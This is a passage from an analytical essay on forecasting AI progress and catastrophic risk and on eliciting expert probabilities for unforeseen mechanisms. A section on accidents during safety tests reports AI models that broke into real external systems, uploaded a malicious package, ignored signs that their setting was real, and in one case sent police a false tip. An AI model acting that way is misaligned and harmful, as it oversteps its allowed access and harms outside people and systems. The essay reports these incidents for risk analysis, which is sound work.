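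By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI test results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. One was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

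The four surprises in the same direction are closer to one observation than to four, because the outcomes all depended on how fast AI improved in general. If four independent events each had a 25% chance, all four would happen only about 0.4% of the time. If the four always happened together, the chance would be 25%. The forecasts were also of scores and dates, which a forecaster can get wrong for many reasons besides a missing mechanism.

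An earlier contest gives a better comparison. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked superforecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best system scored about 50%. Steinhardt made his own forecast for 2023, and the result, 69.6%, fell at its 41st percentile, slightly below his median. The superforecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That a specialist could make a reasonable forecast a year after the surprise suggests that the superforecasters' second miss, at least, came from underestimating a trend that others could already see.

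### Reasoning at run time

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a system. In 2024 OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This takes more computation at run time, when the model is responding to a question. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that worked.

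A forecast that treats ability as a function of training compute alone can't represent the gain from extra work at run time. Tripling the time a system spends on a problem leaves the forecast unchanged, so run-time work passes the test for a missing mechanism. Reinforcement learning is a less clear case because it uses training compute. A forecast could include that compute but still be wrong about how much each unit improves ability.

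The effect seems to have been large. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the best systems' scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If an index had been gaining 10 points a year and that rate doubled, someone who extended the old trend for two years would predict a gain of 20 points, but the actual gain would be 40.

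Run-time computation was already a known mechanism in 2016. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player that year, combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves during the game. Forecasters who left such methods out of their models of language systems were omitting a known mechanism, although before 2024 they had little evidence about how much these methods would help.

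After 2024, this excuse no longer applied, and forecasters made a different kind of error. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd named four drivers of progress: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, run-time computation, and software that lets models act as agents. Later that year Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had named the right drivers but underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd had often placed forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, in case progress slowed again.

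Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026. Her middle estimate was that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that a model released soon afterward already managed about 12 hours, up from about five, though that measurement's range was 5 to 66 hours. Forecasters who know about a process can still err in either direction. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour tasks within reach by August 2025, but progress was slower.

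The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof that Live Science covered in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The survey's dates don't show why the researchers expected it to take so long. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, attributes his error to expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. He overestimated an obstacle, which is nearly the opposite of leaving out a mechanism.

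### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their predicted dates for very advanced AI much earlier. Much of the new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

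The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own development during that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had at that time given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. The whole group now expects AI to have that ability in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

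*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) already included the process behind the surprise, in which AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. It assumed a smaller effect than the AI Futures Project's previous model had, which was a significant reason its date for fully automated coding was three to five years later. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also changed numbers, mainly by assuming faster growth in task length and a lower requirement for automating coding.

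The group's model predicted automated coding from task length, but nobody knew what length, if any, would be enough. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried to fix this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates hardly changed, and they felt somewhat more confident. But the ozone calculations had also been fairly steady for four years before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported in 1985, so steady forecasts don't rule out a missing mechanism.

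Lifland and colleagues don't know what they missed. They considered changes to both the parameters and the model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their new forecasts keeps the old model, selects only the runs that match METR's estimates, and gives a median date of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best researchers. Stolarski and Douglass screened their ozone runs in the same way, and the method has the same weakness. If the model lacks a process, the runs that match today's speed may do so for the wrong reasons and forecast next year's poorly.

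Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement provides limited support, because several rely on figures from Anthropic. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The acceleration may instead have come mostly from reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models account for the 2024 break in the trend, while Anthropic's models had a similar break only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. Anthropic may have got the same improvement from reasoning models a year after OpenAI. If so, forecasters who attribute the acceleration to AI-driven research are crediting the wrong process, which is an example of negative learning.

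A one-time gain would leave progress fast but steady, but if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The public scores follow a roughly straight line after Anthropic's break, which slightly favors a one-time gain, but there are few data points. METR had three months of access to the company and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

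The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed both his forecast and the structure of his argument. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI could do extremely well on problems with checkable answers, even if it couldn't ask profound questions. He argues that much AI research consists of such problems.

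Patel stressed for a year and a half that current models learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still accepts this, but now thinks that AI systems good at research could help remove the limitation. His earlier view seems to have given too little weight to the possibility of AI improving AI, even though I. J. Good had described in the 1960s how machines could design better machines.

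The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). Either a faster trend or a newly included process could explain this change, so the dates alone aren't evidence of a missing mechanism.

### Accidents during safety tests

The record also includes a route to harm that had little to do with dates. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that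 their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The parts of this route were familiar. People have discussed AI escaping from isolation for decades, and wrong network settings are a common cause of security failures. The combination is more unusual, because a test meant to measure a danger caused the harm, and telling the AI models that nothing was real made them less careful. Someone may have described this combination beforehand, but the quantitative risk models discussed earlier did not include it. Murray and colleagues' nine cyberattack scenarios all begin with human attackers. Carlsmith's premises concern systems that seek power in unintended ways, whereas these AI models were carrying out the tasks they had been given.

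These incidents didn't prove any published probability wrong, but they show how a model of deliberate attacks can assign zero probability to a likely event. Suppose each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental internet connection. Over 5,000 independent tests, the chance of at least one connection is more than 99%. A forecaster would still need to estimate how often the AI does damage once it is connected.

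Other accidents don't fit the same description. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October report in which Anthropic said that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. That should prevent many accidents of this kind, including ones nobody has listed, but it offers less protection when customers use a model that needs internet access.

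### Brakes that forecasts may leave out

Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario could have left out something that slows progress, or it could have used optimistic numbers for reasonable processes, and the slower pace alone doesn't show which.

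AI progress could be slowed if AI speeds up the engineering in research much more than the invention of new methods. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

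Suppose researchers spend half their time inventing methods and half on engineering, and AI makes the engineering ten times faster. Research as a whole then goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if AI made the engineering instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast. Research that has sped up 1.7 times could therefore be close to a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. This is evidence against a nearby limit, though a bottleneck may be hard to see until the work around it speeds up.

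Tests may also overstate how useful AI is in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from test scores with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at the 2025 rate of 135 days per doubling, a constant gap would delay real-world ability by a little under two years. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay and be stronger evidence than a constant gap that the forecasts leave out something about real work.

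Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, more than a decade after Kokotajlo's. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both forecasts include this feedback and the limits on it but differ on how strong the limits are, so the gap between their dates is a poor example of a missing mechanism.

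People's reactions could also slow AI development. During the Covid pandemic, many people stayed home when hospitals filled up, even where no law required it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how a forecast that left out this reaction exaggerated the difference between countries with and without lockdowns. Lifland and colleagues explicitly make their forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. People can easily omit that condition when they repeat the date, much as readers in 2007 repeated the IPCC's sea-level range without the caveat about ice flow.

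## How should experts be asked about mechanisms nobody has named?

Forecasters who suspect their list of mechanisms is incomplete can ask experts for the probability of "anything else". Experts can usually give a number, but it depends heavily on which causes the question already names. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on everyday problems, such as a car that won't start.

### The car that wouldn't start

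A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one that showed why a car might not start. The full tree had six main categories, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the six deleted. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

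Deleting a category doesn't stop batteries from going flat. It only moves those failures into "all other problems", which should grow by the same amount. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Who answered, and what the short tree left out | "All other", full tree | "All other", short tree | Short-tree answer that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
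| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

In the first row, the deleted categories had accounted for 39% of failures, but "all other problems" grew by only 6 percentage points. Most of the rest went to the categories still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

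The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since about 41% of the deleted probability went to the mechanics' "all other" category, compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. The difference is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing categories.

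In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a short tree also thought that a failure to start was less likely overall. This result is more worrying for risk forecasts because it means a short list of causes can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as the share assigned to "anything else".

The last column of the table comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. So the experiment shows that the two sets of answers contradict each other, but not which set is closer to the truth.

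Doctors have also judged a group of diagnoses more likely when some of them were named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and they put "none of the above" at 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

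### Why naming a cause makes it seem more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If H is one description and A is the alternative, then:

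judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

A vague description has less support than the total its parts would have if someone named them separately. Suppose a known cause and "anything else" each have a support of 3, so each is judged 50% likely. If someone then names three causes that belong under "anything else", each with a support of 2, their total support is 6 and their combined judged probability is 67%, even though nothing about the world has changed.

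Forgetting is part of the reason, since a list reminds people of causes they had overlooked. But Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect when there were no causes to remember. They described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians and asked each for the probability of only one outcome. The average answers were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These four outcomes cover every possibility, yet the averages add to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about and too little to the others.

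When there were only two outcomes, medical students' estimates added up to about 100%. Those asked about a patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay said 78%, and those asked about the same patient's chance of dying during it said 21%. Support theory predicts that such pairs add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs that added up to more and others that added up to less.

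Another explanation is that people start by dividing the probability equally among whatever categories they see, then don't adjust enough for what they know. Fox and Clemen defend this account in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), and found the bias even among leading experts in decision analysis. The wording of a question can also produce it. For example, asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, but asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025), a replication with 603 participants, mostly confirmed earlier findings of this wording effect, but the effects were weaker than in the original experiments and some didn't replicate consistently.

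Equal division can't explain the whole car result. It would give 57% of the probability to four of the seven categories in the full tree and 25% to one of the four in the short tree, a drop of 32 percentage points. The students' answers dropped by 33 points with one short tree and 38 with the other. To drop that far by equal division alone, they would have had to ignore everything they knew about cars, and they clearly didn't, because they gave the battery much more than an equal share. Equal division more easily explains the physicians' drop from 69% to 50%.

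### When a long list inflates the total

Naming as many causes as possible may keep people from neglecting what a short list leaves out, but it can also inflate their estimates, as the 164% total shows. Redelmeier and colleagues report that all four groups' estimates were above published survival figures for heart attack patients.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model of how such an excess could arise. People imagine a number of cases, N, and count how many fit the description. Because a small sample is unreliable, they pull the answer toward the middle, as if they had also seen α cases that fit and α that didn't. The pull adds a little to each small probability, so the separate estimates for M causes add up to more than a single estimate for the whole group:

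excess = (M − 1) × α / (N + 2α)

If N is 18 and α is 1, an expert who believes that each of ten pathways has a 1% chance would answer 5.9% for each, or 59% in total. Asked about all ten as a group, the same expert would answer 14%. The excess is 45 percentage points, five for each pathway after the first. These figures exaggerate the problem, because careful experts can give answers well below 5%, but experiments have found that the excess grows with the number of causes.

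Talking about a remote danger can also make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues recall how genetic researchers in the 1970s publicly raised hypothetical risks from new organisms, then saw the public treat those risks as real. A group of AI experts that spends a day describing unlikely catastrophes could likewise come to think them more likely.

Brainstorming many causes can lower the share people give to the catch-all. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had come up with many extra causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had come up with only a few. Thinking of many causes was hard, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. This mostly affected people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had thought of. An interviewer who asks an expert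 for ten more ways this could happen may therefore get a lower catch-all than one who asks for two, depending on how much the expert knows.

### Asking climate scientists about surprise

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 American climate scientists. They asked for probability distributions for quantities such as climate sensitivity, and also how 15 years of well-funded research would change the scientists' uncertainty. Many of the scientists saw a real chance that their uncertainty would grow. Asking about future research is an indirect way to ask about missing mechanisms. Better measurements of known processes should narrow a range, so an expert who expects a wider one probably suspects that researchers will find something new. The expert also doesn't have to give a probability for something they can't describe. But the answer doesn't show how far the estimate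 might move or in which direction.

Ice-sheet researchers have often asked experts about an outcome without specifying a mechanism. In 2002 David Vaughan and John Spouge reported that a panel gave a 5% chance that a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would be raising sea level by at least 10 millimeters a year within 200 years. The wording covers every route to such a collapse, including runaway ice-cliff failure, which modelers added to their projections more than a decade later. But an outcome question only allows experts to include unknown mechanisms and doesn't ensure that they do. The 1978 follow-up on cars suggests that they will still give a lower total if they have only a few causes in mind.

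In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts for more detail. The experts considered the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets at four dates, from 2050 to 2300, under two levels of warming. For each combination, they gave low, middle and high figures for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe this design in *Scalable Delphi*, where they reran the study with AI systems.

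These categories are a good compromise. Any ice that an ice sheet loses to the sea by flowing or breaking off counts as discharge, whether or not anyone has described the process. If the questions had listed faster sliding, shelf breakup and cliff collapse separately, a process such as seawater melting the ice from below would have had no obvious place. AI questions could likewise divide catastrophes by what finally does the damage, such as a pathogen or the loss of political control, and leave the earlier steps open. This works only if the broad categories cover everything, and AI catastrophes have no equivalent of the physical accounting that limits how an ice sheet can gain or lose mass.

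### Four questions for a range

Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, even for quantities they know well. In one test that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If the ranges had been accurate and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

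The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) tries to reduce this overconfidence. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons, then answer again in private, and the organizers combine the second answers. For each quantity, the organizers ask four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

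Asking for the extremes first keeps experts from fixing on a best guess and adding a small margin. It also seems easier for them to say how confident they are in a range than to imagine one that is exactly 80% likely to be right. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues combined three studies in which health experts and ecologists answered questions of this form. After the researchers adjusted all the ranges to a stated confidence of 80%, about 68% contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier experiments.

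Murray and colleagues sensibly used the protocol for their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. But the evidence for the four questions comes from quantities such as disease rates and animal populations, whose true values the researchers could look up. It doesn't show that the questions help experts notice a missing pathway. In the cyber models, an expert could give an excellent range for every step without ever having a chance to mention a step missing from the diagram. The discussion may do more than the ranges to reveal missing steps, provided the organizers let experts question the diagram.

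### Unforeseen risks in AI forecasts

Few well-known risk estimates give unknown dangers a separate number. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, did so in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimates for individual risks included one in ten for AI that doesn't share human values, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity. Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. In 2024 he reviewed developments in climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice Revisited*, but not in unforeseen risks.

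A separate entry lets readers see the guess and replace it. But Ord's figure for unforeseen risks covers dangers from any technology, so a forecaster can't simply add it to an estimate of AI risk. An unknown way for AI to cause a catastrophe might belong under AI or under unforeseen risks, and some of this risk may already be included in his one-in-ten estimate for AI.

The 2022 forecasting tournament seems to offer another estimate, because participants forecast human extinction both from any cause and from particular causes. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% from any cause, 0.38% from AI, 0.07% from nuclear weapons and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Subtracting the three named causes from the total leaves about half a percent, which looks like a forecast for all other causes that is about as large as the named causes combined.

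The subtraction isn't valid, because medians don't add up the way probabilities do. Suppose three forecasters believe that only AI or a pandemic could cause extinction:

| Forecaster | AI | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| B | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 6% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 2%, but the median total is 6%. The gap of four percentage points suggests a large unknown risk that none of the three believes in. Other combinations of answers can hide a catch-all that everyone believes in. Another problem with the specialists' medians is that they describe different groups, since the figures for AI came from AI specialists and those for nuclear weapons from nuclear specialists.

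Subtracting each person's named risks from that person's own total before taking the median avoids this problem. The remainder still includes named causes the organizers didn't ask about and any inconsistency in the person's answers. A direct question about unnamed causes would make it easier to separate them from the rest of the remainder.

Some forecasters publish their overall judgment next to a model's output. In the 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project gave the dates from its models and then an "all-things-considered" date that allowed for factors outside them. This is better than publishing the model's output alone, because readers can see how large the adjustment is. But a single adjustment can reflect missing mechanisms, doubts about the numbers and respect for other people's forecasts. Eli Lifland's 2025 adjustment was toward a later date, but readers can't tell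 from the date how much of the change was an allowance for missing mechanisms.

### Can AI systems stand in for experts?

Interviewing experts is slow and expensive, so some AI risk models use AI systems in their place. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer independently, see an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their answers. A three-round study with people usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz tested a version that replaced the people with five copies of one AI model, each told to act as a different kind of specialist.

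The simulated experts were good at estimating how many tasks an AI agent had completed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by an average of only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Their ranges were much less reliable and contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In the ice-sheet study, both models' middle estimates for 2050 with high warming were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human experts' 120. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

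The more basic problem is that five copies of a model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the specialist role altered a first answer by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the underlying model altered it by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw one another's reasons, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that no pathway is missing, as was agreement among the nine ozone models in 1985.

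One question in the same study shows how models can share an error. The briefing stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about how much a victim who pays hands over, but its wording was ambiguous. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from the result, $165,000. The models came from different companies, so using several models isn't complete protection either. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the simulated experts' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. They could do this because they had human answers for comparison, which nobody has for an unconceived mechanism.

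Lorenz and Fritz recommend the method for estimating specified quantities from a supplied set of evidence, and it seems reasonable for that. Its accuracy on that task isn't evidence that it can judge what the specification left out. Researchers could easily test AI systems for this by showing one copy of a model a full fault tree and a fresh copy the same tree with a branch deleted. The two copies would differ only in what they had seen, whereas the 1978 experimenters had to compare different groups of people. AI systems may also be more useful for proposing pathways, which people can then check, than for estimating the probability of those nobody has proposed.

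### A set of questions for AI risk

The experiments suggest asking for the same probability in several ways, because each way has a different bias. Suppose organizers want to know whether AI will cause some precisely defined catastrophe before 2040. One expert's answers might look like this:

| Question | Example answer | Evidence for asking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the chance of the catastrophe from any cause? | 5% | Tested: a short list of causes can lower the answer |
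| 2. Working alone, which pathways can you think of? | 12 pathways | Partly tested: lists remind people of causes |
| 3. What is the chance of each pathway on the group's combined list? | Adds up to 4.5% | Tested: separate answers tend to add up to too much |
| 4. What is the chance that any pathway on the list causes it? | 3.5% | Partly tested, through comparisons of parts with wholes |
| 5. What is the chance that something not on the list causes it? | 3% | Tested: the answer depends on the length of the list |
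| 6. How often did comparable forecasts miss the main cause? | 5 times in 20 | Untested |
| 7. What would make you double or halve your answer to question 5? | A serious incident with an unlisted cause | Untested |

The total comes first so that the list can't influence it. Organizers could also ask half the experts question 1 after the list, to measure how much the list affects answers in their own study.

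Experts should write their lists before they see anyone else's, partly because the overlap between lists can be used to estimate how many pathways nobody has named. Suppose one expert names 12 pathways, another names 10, and six appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's pathways. If the second expert's 10 pathways are also about half of all pathways, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different pathways, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some of the animals, then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Experts who read the same papers will tend to name the same pathways, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous the missing pathways are.

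For questions 3 to 5, the organizers need a rule for catastrophes with several causes, such as assigning each catastrophe to the pathway that contributes most. Otherwise the expert may count the same catastrophe twice.

The example answers contradict each other. The listed pathways and the catch-all add up to 6.5% (3.5 + 3), but the expert's total is 5%. Subtracting the answer to question 4 from the total gives a catch-all of 1.5%, half the direct answer. There is some reason to prefer the subtracted figure. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model in which each judgment blends the evidence for an event with a prior belief. If that prior belief raises the answers to questions 1 and 4 by the same amount, subtraction cancels the increase, but the answer to question 5 still includes it. However, the subtracted figure would be too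 low if the expert had only a few causes in mind when giving the total. The organizers should show the expert the contradiction, ask for a revision, and keep both sets of answers.

Question 6 gives the expert evidence from outside the list. If comparable forecasts missed the main cause in a quarter of cases, the listed pathways might account for about three-quarters of the risk. With 3.5% for the listed pathways, the total would be about 4.7%, and the catch-all about 1.2%. The weak point is the choice of comparable forecasts. A list made from memory will exaggerate the failure rate, because people remember failures such as the ozone hole forecasts and have mostly forgotten the assessments that left out nothing important. The organizers should choose the forecasts by a rule, such as including every published assessment of one type of plant, before they look at what happened.

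Past failures are also useful as prompts. Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of expert mistake. Designers had placed the control cables of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama close together, so one fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems. Levees encouraged people to build on flood plains, and the average yearly damage rose even though floods became rarer. An interviewer could ask whether an AI forecast contains anything similar, such as several safeguards that depend on the same model, or a precaution that encourages people to take more risks. These prompts are likely to turn up known omissions, which can be added to the list with their own probabilities. The organizers should then ask question 5 again, because the category it refers to will be smaller.

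The last question makes it harder for an expert to keep the catch-all estimate at a convenient level regardless of the evidence. An expert might write that one serious AI incident with an unlisted cause would raise the estimate from 3% to 6%, and that five years of incidents with only listed causes would lower it from 3% to 1.5%. These thresholds are guesses, but others can check whether the expert followed them.

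None of the experiments described here compared catch-all estimates with how often unlisted causes mattered, so it is unknown whether the full set of questions would give better answers than a single careful guess. Researchers could test this using old safety assessments from industries with long accident records. They could give engineers the original list of hazards, without telling them what happened later, and see which way of asking produces estimates closest to the share of later accidents whose causes were not on the list.

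## What can be done besides adjusting the numbers?

Forecasters can compare several models, search for new pathways, and watch for early signs of trouble. The people who use their forecasts can choose precautions that don't depend on the forecast being complete. Comparing models and searching for pathways help mostly with known omissions. Monitoring and rules that can change quickly protect better against mechanisms nobody has thought of, because they can work before anyone has explained the danger.

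### Averaging several models

The 2026 workshop held by Jackson and colleagues produced two arguments for having many AI risk models instead of a single standard one. First, different decisions, such as setting a safety threshold and comparing safeguards, may need different models. Second, people can check imperfect models against one another. Agreement among models with different assumptions is reassuring, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

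*Bayesian model averaging* combines the models, giving each one a weight that depends on how well it predicted past observations:

combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is one model's probability, and the weights w add up to 1. If three models put a risk at 2%, 4% and 9%, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined risk is 4%. Jackson and colleagues note that in weather forecasting this method gives well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but there are no past AI catastrophes to set the weights, so they would have to come from judgment or from smaller incidents.

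A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the model results that go into it. The six one-dimensional ozone models of 1985 all lacked the surface reactions, and no weighting of them could have given an eventual ozone loss above about 9% for steady CFC emissions.

In the 1985 comparison, Johnston and colleagues gave every team the same reaction rates, which made a shared omission more likely. This was a sensible way to test how much the results depended on each team's treatment of air movement and its numerical methods, but the spread of results reflected almost none of the uncertainty about the chemistry. AI modelers could easily do the same. Jackson and colleagues suggest that teams might share standard components, such as lists of an attacker's steps, to save work and make results comparable, but a step missing from a shared list will be missing from every model that relies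 on it.

An ensemble can help with a known omission if one team includes the missing mechanism. Suppose five ozone models had given a loss of 6%, and a sixth, with a guessed rate for the surface reactions, had given 20%. The plain average is 8.3%, which hides the possibility of a much larger loss. It would have been better to publish the sixth result separately, as the IPCC later did with its high-impact storyline for sea level. Weighting the models by past performance might have hidden that possibility further, since the 1985 screening had already rejected runs with that much reactive chlorine. Adding teams helps with an unconceived mechanism only if one of them thinks of it.

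### Scenario writers and underwriters

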